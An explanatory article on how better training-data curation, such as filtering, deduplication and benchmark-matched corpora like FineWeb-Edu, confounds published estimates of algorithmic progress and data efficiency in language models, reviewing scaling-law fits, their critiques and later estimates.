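# Training-data curation as a confound in measured trends of AI data efficiency

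## How data needs are measured, and why better data confounds the trend

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts what comes next at each point in a very large body of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, to improve the predictions. Developers have needed less computation and less text each year to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the necessary computation halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

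Researchers usually call this fall algorithmic progress, which suggests better learning methods, but the training text also improved over the same years. A contributor to several of the published estimates concedes in a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that the term is probably a misnomer, since much of the gain may come from better data. How much is hard to tell from the historical record because of what the estimates measure.

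### Text, recipe and test

Models read text as tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split a web collection of 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A different token vocabulary would have given a different count, so token figures for two models are only loosely comparable unless both models use the same vocabulary.

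The corpus is the body of text used for pretraining. Developers normally start with a larger candidate pool, such as a crawl of the web, and curate it by extracting the text from the page code, removing duplicates, filtering, mixing sources, and sometimes rewriting documents. A quality filter is a rule or classifier that scores documents and keeps those above a threshold. The training recipe is everything about training other than the corpus, including the architecture, the optimiser, the initial parameter values, and the learning-rate schedule (how large the adjustments are at each point in the run). Curation can still affect the recipe. For example, the number of epochs, or complete passes over the corpus, is a recipe setting, but a strict filter leaves less text and may force a developer to repeat it.

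Developers most often judge the result by its loss on text held out from training. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and lower is better for both. A perplexity of 7 is about the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported a perplexity of 7.16 on a set of Wikipedia articles for the model Chinchilla, against 7.75 for an older model, Gopher.

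Benchmark scores are the other common measure. MMLU, for instance, has exam-like questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

Loss is a poor way to compare training corpora because its value depends on the held-out text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compares models trained on 100 million tokens of C4, a widely used web corpus, with models trained on a version with more of the duplicates removed. When tested on ordinary C4, the models trained on the cleaner text had higher loss. Yet Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that models trained on deduplicated text reached the same or better accuracy in fewer training steps. Part of the explanation may be that learning the clutter in ordinary C4 lowers a model's loss on ordinary C4.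 For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used benchmark scores instead of loss to compare models trained with combinations of recipes and corpora from different years.

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training corpus, inflates benchmark scores. Lee and colleagues found that overlap with the training text affected over 4% of the validation sets of standard corpora. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's perplexity advantage over Gopher might be partly due to leakage, since Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text. A milder problem that is harder to guard against is training on the test task, in which the corpus contains material that resembles the test in form or content but none of its actual questions.

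### Data efficiency is not compute efficiency

Data efficiency is how few training tokens a learner needs to reach a stated level on a stated test. This number depends on the learner, the corpus and the test, so a claim that a model "is data-efficient" is incomplete unless it names the corpus and the test. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss with fewer tokens, so the learner's size matters too.

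A change's token multiplier is the factor by which it reduces the number of training tokens needed. A direct way to measure it is to train a baseline, then count how many tokens the modified run takes to reach the baseline's final loss. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) uses this procedure to evaluate an extra training stage before pretraining.

Compute efficiency asks instead how much arithmetic the run takes. The standard approximation is

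C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of floating-point operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. To process one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations; working out the adjustments afterwards costs about twice as much again, another 4N. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. D here counts every token the model processes, so text that it reads in four epochs counts four times.

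A compute multiplier, or compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a change reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. Researchers plot performance against compute for the old and new methods, pick a performance level that both reach, and divide the compute the old method needs at that level by the compute the new one needs.

Compute efficiency and data efficiency can move in opposite directions. Chinchilla had about the same compute budget as Gopher and beat it on most tests, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It was more compute-efficient but used more data, because a smaller model needs more tokens to reach a given loss. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues study the opposite trade. They fix the amount of text and let compute grow without limit, reasoning that compute is growing much faster than the supply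 of web text. Their best setting for weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters close to zero, was 30 times the usual one, so the best training recipe evidently depends on whether text or compute is scarce.

### Converting one gain into the other

If a new recipe reaches the old score with a ninth of the compute, the saving in tokens depends on how model size changes.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that a growing budget is best spent by increasing N and D in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Power Lines* (2025), replications found similar results. Write M for the ratio D/N. Substituting N = D/M into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/M, and therefore

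D = √(CM/6),

a formula that appears in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). While M stays constant, tokens grow with the square root of compute. An old run with 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens costs about 1.08 × 10²¹ operations. A ninth of that, 1.2 × 10²⁰, pays for 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. The compute multiplier is 9x and the token multiplier only 3x, because the other factor of three went into a smaller model.

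When model size (N) is fixed, training compute (C) is proportional to the number of training tokens (D), so a 9x compute multiplier is also a 9x token multiplier. Anyone who quotes a compute trend as a trend in data needs is assuming a fixed model size, often without noticing.

The square root is an approximation. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent on tokens in three ways and got 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54, so 9x the compute means 3.0x to 3.3x the tokens. With the older exponent of Kaplan and colleagues, 0.27, it would be 1.8x. The formula also holds only while M is constant, whether high or low, and M sometimes changes. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, many developers deliberately go far above 20 tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run.

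Better text may also change M, the best ratio of tokens to parameters. *ScalingFilter* (2024), citing earlier experiments on several corpora, reports that with higher-quality data, more of any increase in compute should go to model size. If a new corpus cut compute ninefold and also lowered M from 20 to 10, tokens would fall by about 4.2x, compared with 3x if M stayed the same. The square root of the compute saving may therefore understate the token saving when the gain comes from data.

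### Two changes at once

A confound is a factor that changes along with the one being studied and also affects the outcome, so in a simple comparison the combined effect of both can look like the effect of one. If a hospital introduces a new drug and a new nursing routine in the same month, comparing recovery rates before and after won't show how much each contributed.

New language models tend to change the training recipe and the corpus at the same time, and developers rarely train models that change only one. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the researcher Beren Millidge (2025) gives the example of a model on the scale of GPT-4 trained on the kind of text used for GPT-3. He expects that it would have been substantially worse on every benchmark, but nobody released such a model and probably nobody trained one. Without that comparison, it is easy to credit gains from better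 text to scale or algorithms. Millidge says that he offers experience rather than detailed evidence.

An invented example shows what the missing combinations would settle. Suppose that these are the tokens needed for the same score on the same test, with model size equal throughout:

| | Old corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| **Old recipe** | 100 billion | 25 billion |
| **New recipe** | 50 billion | 12.5 billion |

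A historical trend includes only the top-left and bottom-right cells, between which the tokens needed fall from 100 billion to 12.5 billion, a factor of 8. From those two cells alone, the new corpus could have caused all of the fall or none of it. The other two cells make it possible to separate the effects. The new corpus cuts the tokens needed by 4x with either recipe, and the new recipe cuts them by 2x on either corpus.

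Because the gains multiply, their shares of the progress have to be calculated from logarithms. The 8x gain is three doublings, two from the corpus and one from the recipe, so data accounts for two thirds of the progress and the recipe for one third. Shares based on raw token savings would depend on the order of the changes, since the new corpus saves 75 billion tokens if it is introduced first but 37.5 billion if it is introduced second. Logarithmic shares also stay the same when the gains are converted to compute. If model size had grown in step with tokens, the 8x gain would be 64x in compute, with 16x from the corpus and 4x from the recipe, which doubles every logarithm and leaves their ratios unchanged.

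Real effects may not multiply so neatly. If the run with both changes had needed only 10 billion tokens, the new corpus would have cut data needs by 4x under the old recipe and 5x under the new one, and the split would depend on which change is counted first. A project proposal on the funding site Manifund would handle this with a Shapley decomposition, a rule from game theory that averages over the possible orders. In this example, it would attribute about 65% of the total reduction, measured on a log scale, to the corpus. The method still requires results for all four combinations of old and new corpus and recipe.

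### What "better data" can mean

Even a completed table would leave something open, because "new corpus" can stand for at least three different improvements.

The plainest is less noise and duplication. Lee and colleagues found a single 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4; the later copies cost as much compute as the first and teach next to nothing. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, build this into the usual formula for loss:

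L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E.

E is the loss that no model can remove, the first term is the penalty for a model's finite size, and the middle term is the penalty for limited text. Q measures data quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and is 0.9 when a tenth of the tokens are corrupted. Lowering Q has the same effect on loss as having fewer tokens. The researchers tested the formula by adding controlled amounts of noise to text, at seven quality levels and three dataset sizes.

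Documents that are clean and unduplicated can still differ in how much information they carry per token. One might explain how a proof works while another lists the opening hours of shops. The formula from Subramanyam and colleagues allows for this with a term for how much a corpus covers, but their experiments varied noise, so the evidence for the formula is mostly about noise.

Curation can also raise benchmark scores by making the training data more like the tests. Millidge suggests, cynically, that "high quality" means aligned with the evaluations, and he compares recent models to a child whose whole upbringing has been preparation for one exam. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) measures this effect directly. Its method ranks web documents by their similarity to the practice questions of ten benchmarks and keeps the highest-ranked ones, after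 a check for overlap with the test questions. This selection gave a compute multiplier of 4.7x over unfiltered text and 2.1x over DCLM-Baseline, a strong filtered corpus. Narrow preparation doesn't explain the whole gain, however, since selection aimed at 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat the existing corpora on the original ten.

One filter can do several of these jobs at once. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers that learn to tell a small trusted collection from a general web crawl and then keep the highest-scoring part of the crawl. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on a benchmark of school science questions, but loss on the trusted collection itself often got worse, sometimes worse than with no filter. The score depends on the ratio of a document's likelihood in the trusted set to its likelihood in the crawl,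 so a document can score well largely by being unlike the crawl. The filter was removing clutter more than it was selecting text like the trusted set. But the part of the trusted set it favoured was also the part closest to the benchmark, so the filter removed noise and matched the test at the same time.

The distinction matters for any trend because savings from cleaner or denser text should also appear on tests that nobody consulted while building the corpus, while savings from matching the corpus to a test should shrink there. FineWeb-Edu's educational web pages, the filtered crawls of DataComp-LM and Nemotron-CC, and the textbook-style text behind the phi models combine cleaner text, denser text and test matching in different proportions. Researchers should therefore check each one on such tests before counting its multiplier as a general gain in data efficiency.

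## The published trend: Ho et al.'s estimate and its successors

Most discussions of algorithmic progress start from the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Anson Ho and eight colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, gathered results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, including 25 models that they evaluated themselves. For 231 of the models, they had the perplexity score, publication date, parameter count and training set size that the analysis needed. The results span 2012 to 2023, and the scores came from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. Researchers have long used both collections to test language models, whereas most recent benchmarks become too easy within a year or two.

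The estimate comes from fitting a formula to these records, with no new training runs, so the factors the formula omits matter a good deal.

### A scaling law with a date in it

The starting point is the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and E is the part of the loss L that no model can remove. A and B set the size of the penalties for a finite model and a finite corpus, while α and β determine how quickly those penalties shrink. Ho and his co-authors replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar:

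N_eff = N · e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(β′(Y − Y₀)).

Y is the publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference date, and α′ and β′ are yearly growth rates. Putting these into the scaling law gives

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀)),

with α_year = αα′ and β_year = ββ′. So a later model should have a lower loss than an earlier one even if N and D are the same. If β′ were 0.46, for instance, 100 billion tokens would do as much for a model published three years after the reference date as about 400 billion tokens did at that date.

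Better data enters through β′. The dataset records how many tokens each model read but nothing about how good they were. Suppose that better recipes raise the value of a token at a rate ρ per year and better corpora raise it at a rate κ. Then, writing t for Y − Y₀,

D_eff = D · e^(ρt) · e^(κt) = D · e^((ρ+κ)t),

and β′ is simply ρ + κ. Every split with the same sum fits the records equally well, so a β′ of 0.46 could be all optimiser or all filtering. In the formula of Subramanyam and colleagues, the quality term Q^γ multiplies D^β in exactly the place where the date term stands here. If Q rises over the years and nobody records it, the date picks up its effect. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* lists this among its limitations, and states that the measured savings include improvements in data quality as well as in algorithms.

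Filtering alone can lower perplexity on Wikipedia text, so the trend must include at least some gains from curation. The choice of test may still limit their effect, since a cleaner web corpus doesn't obviously help a model predict Wikipedia articles.

### Eight months, with a wide margin

A quantity that grows at the rate β′ doubles every ln 2/β′ years. Call this doubling time T_D for effective data and T_N for effective parameters. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rates add, and the doubling time for effective compute, T_C, follows from

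1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

T_C is also the time in which the compute needed for a given loss halves. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the results of different versions gave 7.5 months, which the abstract of *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* rounds to 8 and reports with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. A halving time of 8 months means the compute needed falls about 3x per year, and the interval corresponds to yearly reductions of about 1.5x to 64x.

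The first version of the paper, from March 2024, gave an estimate of 8.4 months for the preferred formula, with a narrower 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the economist Parker Whitfill later found a bug in the code, that fixing it changed the numbers little, and that the wider interval comes from a calculation on updated data.

The often-quoted cumulative gain of about 22,000x between 2014 and 2023 comes from the same paper. It compounds one halving every seven and a half months over nine years, which Ho et al. call a naive extrapolation. No comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000x. The figure is also very sensitive to the halving time. Over the same nine years, a halving time of 22 months would give only about 30x, and one of 2 months would give an implausible 2⁵⁴x.

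A more direct check, in an appendix, measures how much less compute later models used to match an earlier model's perplexity. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months for models matching Megatron-LM, from 2019, and every 16.6 months for models matching the later ALiBi. Sustained for nine years, these rates would give gains of about 600x and 90x. Each rate is based on only a handful of models, so they don't refute the fitted trend, but they make 22,000x look like a poor basis for further analysis.

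Part of the trend has a known algorithmic cause, the transformer architecture, which replaced recurrent networks from 2017. Its estimated compute multiplier is 9.6x (90% interval 4.3x to 34.5x), or about 23% of the 22,000x on a log scale. The analysis doesn't attribute the rest to any particular change in recipe or corpus.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* splits the time trend between effective parameters and effective data, and nearly all of it falls on data. The published version drops parameter efficiency from its table of contributions because its share is almost always 0%. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, for example, data efficiency accounts for 24.4% of the improvement, and larger models and more text account for the rest. Taken literally, this split means α′ is close to zero and effective compute grows only through effective data. A 3x yearly fall in required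 compute would then also be a 3x yearly fall in required tokens for a model of fixed size.

Ho revisited this result in February 2026, in the same Epoch AI newsletter. He finds it consistent with the idea that better data drives most of the progress, but calls it "pretty weak evidence". The confidence intervals are very wide, and small changes to the optimisation settings sometimes shifted most of the gain from data efficiency to parameter efficiency. Only the total was reasonably stable. Even a stable result would have left the main question open, because "data efficiency" in this formula is the value a model gets out of each token, and either a better optimiser or a better corpus can raise it.

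### When labs differ within a year

The formula also gives every model published on the same date the same software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this would rule out one company having better algorithms than another in the same year. He adds a term ε for how far a lab is ahead of or behind the average for its date. If the model is so large that only the data term matters, and E is negligible, the loss becomes

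ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε.

The rate of progress is β_year/β. The unobserved term ε biases this estimate if it is correlated with the size of the training set. The two may be correlated, because labs presumably know how good their methods are when they choose their training runs.

If labs with better software also use more text, the regression attributes some of the software's effect to the text. The estimate of β is then too high, less of the improvement is attributed to the date, and progress looks slower than it was. If labs with better software use less text, the error is reversed and progress looks too fast. Whitfill gives reasons to expect either. Skill in data engineering probably goes along with skill in algorithms, which suggests a positive correlation, but a lab that already leads may see no need to pay for a huge training set. Curation is another reason to expect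 a negative correlation, since a strict filter makes a corpus both better and smaller.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran a simulation using the dataset sizes and dates from the original records and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. With a correlation of 0.5 between ε and the log of dataset size, the estimated rate was 16.5%, and with a correlation of −0.5 it was 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed labs differ, and he warns against taking them too seriously.

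He also has a rough check on the real data. β is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit to historical models. Since the rate of progress has β in the denominator, a first pass suggests that the trend overstates progress about ninefold. This would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years if it applied to the whole trend. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

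The ninefold figure probably overstates the problem. Whitfill acknowledges that the two values could differ for many other reasons, and *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. The gap may also arise because the experiments fitted the scaling law with E, whereas the preferred historical version sets E to zero. A formula without E has to fit the whole loss, not only the reducible part, which makes the exponents smaller. This should shrink β and β_year alike, so the ratio between them need not change much, and Ho et al. found that leaving out E made little difference to their halving times. The general objection still holds, because historical records don't show what a lab's model would have scored with another lab's software. Whitfill recommends experiments for that reason.

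### Later estimates

Perplexity on Wikipedia says little about what people now use models for, and the later estimates use measures of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, in which a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then assumed

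capability = k · ln(training compute) + b,

where k is what extra compute buys and b is everything else. To estimate k they needed models that differ only in compute, and they used three families from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Within each family the algorithms and the data are the same. Between families both change, so b includes the corpus as well as the recipe.

The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The yearly fall in compute is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x. Using only Llama 2's k gives 4x, and using only Llama 3.1's gives 20x. The full range is 1x to 50x. The researchers can't explain why Llama 3.1 is so different.

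Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability using time horizons published by the organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes with 50% success. They estimated how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, calculated the growth in "effective" compute needed to explain the historical rise in horizons, and subtracted the growth in actual compute. The remainder is about 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2x to 37x.

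The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by Aaron Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with the least training compute. Depending on the analysis, the compute needed fell by 16x to 60x a year. Estimates from so few points can be extreme. Epoch AI notes that one capability level in the post's results gives 30,000x a year, and lists Scher's overall guess as 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

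| Estimate | Measure | Fall in compute per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, 2024 | Perplexity, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6x | 1x–50x (across model families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon | 3.5x | 2x–37x (95%) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Capability level, 2023–2025 | 20x (overall guess) | 2x–200x (80%) |

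These numbers are not evidence that progress has sped up. The intervals overlap almost entirely, the periods differ, and the newer estimates include some gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. The newer estimates are also more vulnerable to confounding by data curation than the original, because a corpus full of material that resembles exam questions should help much more on benchmarks than on Wikipedia perplexity.

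Distillation makes this worse because developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the usual compute count includes only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capability of BERT, the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. In a trend, that would look like a gain of thirtyfold or more, even though that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Synthetic data, which one model writes for another to learn from, raises the same problem.

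Ho and colleagues tried to deal with this in 2025 by dropping distilled models from their main analysis. With those models included, the estimate was about 5x a year instead of 6x, which is no real difference given the uncertainty. But they could only remove the models they knew were distilled, and companies often don't disclose distillation. Synthetic data was harder to deal with. They thought many recent models had probably used some, but it wasn't clear to them how much, or how much should rule a model out.

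The time-horizon estimate only partly controls for data quality. Whitfill and colleagues measured the effect of compute within two families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, chosen partly because distillation and data quality vary little between the models in each. Ho and colleagues, however, could use Qwen 2.5 only after readmitting distilled models, so the two groups disagree about whether that family is clean. The precaution also applies only to the effect of compute. For the historical trend, Whitfill and colleagues used every non-Chinese model in METR's data with a compute estimate, so their 3.5x includes any improvement in corpora over those years.

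Scher's method is the most sensitive to distillation. It tracks the least training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, often one that a larger model has already reached, and distillation is good at reproducing a larger model's capability with less compute. Any distilled model left in the sample would steepen the trend line.

### Millidge's case for data

All of these estimates measure the improvement left over after accounting for compute. In August 2025, Millidge argued that forecasters should stop calling this remainder algorithmic and instead divide it between algorithms and data, with data as the larger part.

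His main example compares Llama 2, from 2023, with Alibaba's Qwen3, from 2025. He considers their architecture and training set-up practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's corpus, which is larger and much closer to what benchmarks test, with large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web pages. He thinks matching Qwen3 with that kind of text would take orders of magnitude more compute, even if the supply of text were unlimited.

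This is close to the ideal comparison, which would keep the recipe the same and change only the corpus. But the Qwen3 corpus is bigger as well as better, so the amount of training changed too, and nobody has trained a model on text like Llama 2's for as long as Qwen3 was trained. The "orders of magnitude" are Millidge's judgement. It's also unclear how much of the gain would carry over to tests that nobody had in mind when building the corpus. Millidge expects Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, though he adds that no one has reason to care.

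He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he can tell, from large AI developers. He finds it plausible that developers' spending on data is growing as fast as their spending on compute, but says he lacks the figures. Large budgets show that developers expect the data to help, but not how much it helps. Much of the money also goes to expert-written answers and practice environments for reinforcement learning, which developers mostly use after pretraining. This spending may therefore help explain the recent benchmark trends, but it can't explain much of a fall in pretraining perplexity measured only up to 2023.

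The rest of Millidge's argument is by elimination. He can think of few recent changes to architecture or optimisation that had a large effect, and between 2022 and 2024 he saw the core methods stay much the same while models grew and data improved. But he thinks algorithms have begun to contribute more since then, through reinforcement learning and a newer optimiser called Muon, among other things.

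None of this is a measurement. To get one, Millidge suggests training a model on each combination of a 2022 or 2025 recipe with a 2022 or 2025 corpus, with compute held fixed. He says he would bet heavily that the corpus matters more than the recipe.

### Ho's reassessment

Ho took up the argument in his February 2026 article for Epoch AI. By then his best guess was that required compute fell about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, including post-training. At 10x a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient. The two models' algorithms differ in several ways, but he doubts that those differences could explain a gain that large.

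Ho writes that most of the improvement comes from better data, which would fill much of the gap. He finds Millidge's point about synthetic data and distillation the most convincing, because those techniques can clearly save a lot of compute. Data improvements also fit the most recent period better than other explanations do, since capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

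But he isn't sure this explanation fits the numbers, because some of the studies behind the trend try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. He also considers a rival explanation, that some algorithms have an advantage that grows with the scale of training, so a few old inventions keep producing new savings as budgets rise. He thinks both explanations are important but doesn't estimate how much either contributes.

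The first of these doubts is weaker than it looks, because removing the models known to be distilled left the 2025 benchmark estimate almost unchanged. That counts against distillation as the sole cause. But the remaining models could still have learned from synthetic text, and from web text that was extracted, deduplicated and filtered much better than anything available a few years earlier. No study in the table tried to remove the effect of that better processing.

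*AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, has entries up to 16 September 2026. None of the entries after Ho's article is a new estimate of the yearly rate.

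## FineWeb-Edu: filtering the web for educational pages

In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released the web corpus FineWeb and a much smaller one, FineWeb-Edu, which contains only the FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as educational. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they built both in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They trained the same model with the same recipe on each corpus, so the difference in scores comes from the filter alone, which isn't true of most differences in the historical records.

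### From the crawl to FineWeb

Penedo and colleagues started with 96 snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024, taken from the public archive Common Crawl. They extracted the main text of each page and applied basic filters for language, adult content and repetition, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot reduced this to 20 trillion, and further rules, such as dropping pages where few lines end in punctuation, reduced it to 15 trillion. They tested the steps by training small models that differed only in their data, and each step they kept raised the average benchmark score.

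Some plausible steps failed this check. The team first tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots at once, which left 4 trillion tokens and barely improved scores. In one snapshot from 2013, a tenth of the text survived, and a model trained on it did worse than a model trained on the text that had been removed. The surviving pages had more advertising and keyword lists. Pages with no copy in any other snapshot may be worse on average.

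The web also changes over time. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a longer account of the project, describes training 192 small models, two on each snapshot, all with the same recipe. Some snapshots gave far better scores than others, and the last few did well. Phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "rich tapestry", became much more common in those recent snapshots, so machine-written text may have helped, but the team found no conclusive explanation. A developer who runs an unchanged pipeline on a newer snapshot could therefore get a better corpus without any new idea about curation or training.

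### Scoring pages for educational value

Building FineWeb-Edu required judging the educational value of every page in a 15-trillion-token corpus. Running a large language model on that much text would have taken too much compute, so the team used one to label a sample and then trained a much less compute-intensive model to imitate its labels.

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, labelled 460,000 random pages from one 2024 snapshot with scores from 0 to 5, adding a point for each criterion a page met. A page with some basic information on an educational topic gets one point, even if it has advertisements. The third point is for coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula, and the fourth is for something like a textbook chapter, perhaps with exercises and solutions. The prompt specifies primary and grade school level because the team didn't want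 highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers, to get the best scores.

The classifier uses an existing embedding model to turn each page into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear regression to predict Llama's score from those numbers. The team fitted the regression to 410,000 of the labelled pages and used the other 50,000 to check it. They rounded its predictions to whole numbers and kept pages with a score of 3 or more. On the check pages, these keep-or-drop decisions had an F1 score of 82% against Llama's. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of pages kept by the classifier that Llama also scored 3 or more) and recall (the share of pages Llama scored 3 or more that the classifier kept).

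About 9% of FineWeb passed, or 1.3 trillion tokens. Scoring the whole corpus took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

### One recipe on several corpora

The main test used models with 1.71 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens from a single corpus. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

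The best-known result is a comparison with Matrix, the open web corpus that came second on MMLU. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% after 38 billion tokens, while the Matrix model needed about 300 billion to reach a similar score. Penedo and colleagues describe this as "almost 10x fewer tokens". The ratio is about 8, or about 9 if the Matrix run is counted at its full length of 350 billion tokens. The ratio is similar for FineWeb itself, whose model scored 33% after the full 350 billion.

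The learning algorithm did not improve here, and because model size was fixed, the compute required fell by the same factor as the tokens. If required compute falls 3x a year, as Ho et al. estimate from perplexity, an 8x reduction equals nearly two years of progress.

The 8x multiplier is imprecise because MMLU scores rise so slowly with more text. Between 38 billion and 350 billion tokens, the FineWeb-Edu model gained only 3.4 points, or about one point per doubling of the text. A one-point error in either model's score would therefore change the multiplier by a factor of about two, so it could easily be 4x or 16x. Penedo and colleagues report no error bars. The scores are also close to the 25% that random guessing would give.

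MMLU and ARC were not independent tests of the corpus either. The team chose the threshold of 3 partly based on scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and the labelling criteria describe text that resembles preparation for school exams. Some of the gain probably comes from training on the test task, and the headline comparison can't show how much.

The benefit may not carry over to other model sizes and tests either. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), models with 240 million parameters scored 5.0 points higher on language inference, judging whether one statement follows from another, when trained on FineWeb-Edu than when trained on RefinedWeb, an older filtered crawl. At 1 billion parameters, FineWeb-Edu lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The educational filter isn't the only difference between the two datasets, because FineWeb-Edu wasn't made from RefinedWeb. Still, the effect changes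 sign with model size, so a single multiplier can't describe it. FineWeb-Edu also does less well in DataComp-LM's test set-up.

### Where the filtered text does worse

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The filter slightly lowered HellaSwag scores in the 350-billion-token run, so its token multiplier on this benchmark is below one. Hugging Face reports that a threshold above 3 further improved results on knowledge tests but significantly lowered scores on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

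The change in topics may explain some of this. Penedo and colleagues grouped 50,000 pages from each corpus by subject. The share of pages about education, learning and teaching was 3.2 percentage points higher in FineWeb-Edu, and the share about history, culture and politics was 2.2 points higher. The share about business, finance and law was 3.2 points lower, and the shares about film, travel, recipes and sport also fell. A model trained on fewer recipes and match reports has less relevant material for answering questions about cooking or ball games.

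Perplexity gives a more detailed picture. The team measured it for both models on Paloma, a collection of texts from many kinds of sources.

| Test text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages (Common Crawl) | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 32.3 | 23.4 |
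| Wikipedia, general sample | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| Wikipedia, natural sciences | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| Wikipedia, arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |

If the filter only removed noise, results on ordinary web pages should have worsened much less. Nait Saada and colleagues used this idea to test whether a filter measures quality. Generally better text should be easier to learn from, so a model trained on it should do better, even on messy text, than a model trained on messy text. They saw this when they mixed clean and deliberately corrupted documents, but not when they ranked documents with a quality classifier. They concluded that such classifiers mostly pick up style and subject matter. They didn't test FineWeb-Edu, but its perplexities are consistent with that conclusion.

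### A filter that looks like a better algorithm

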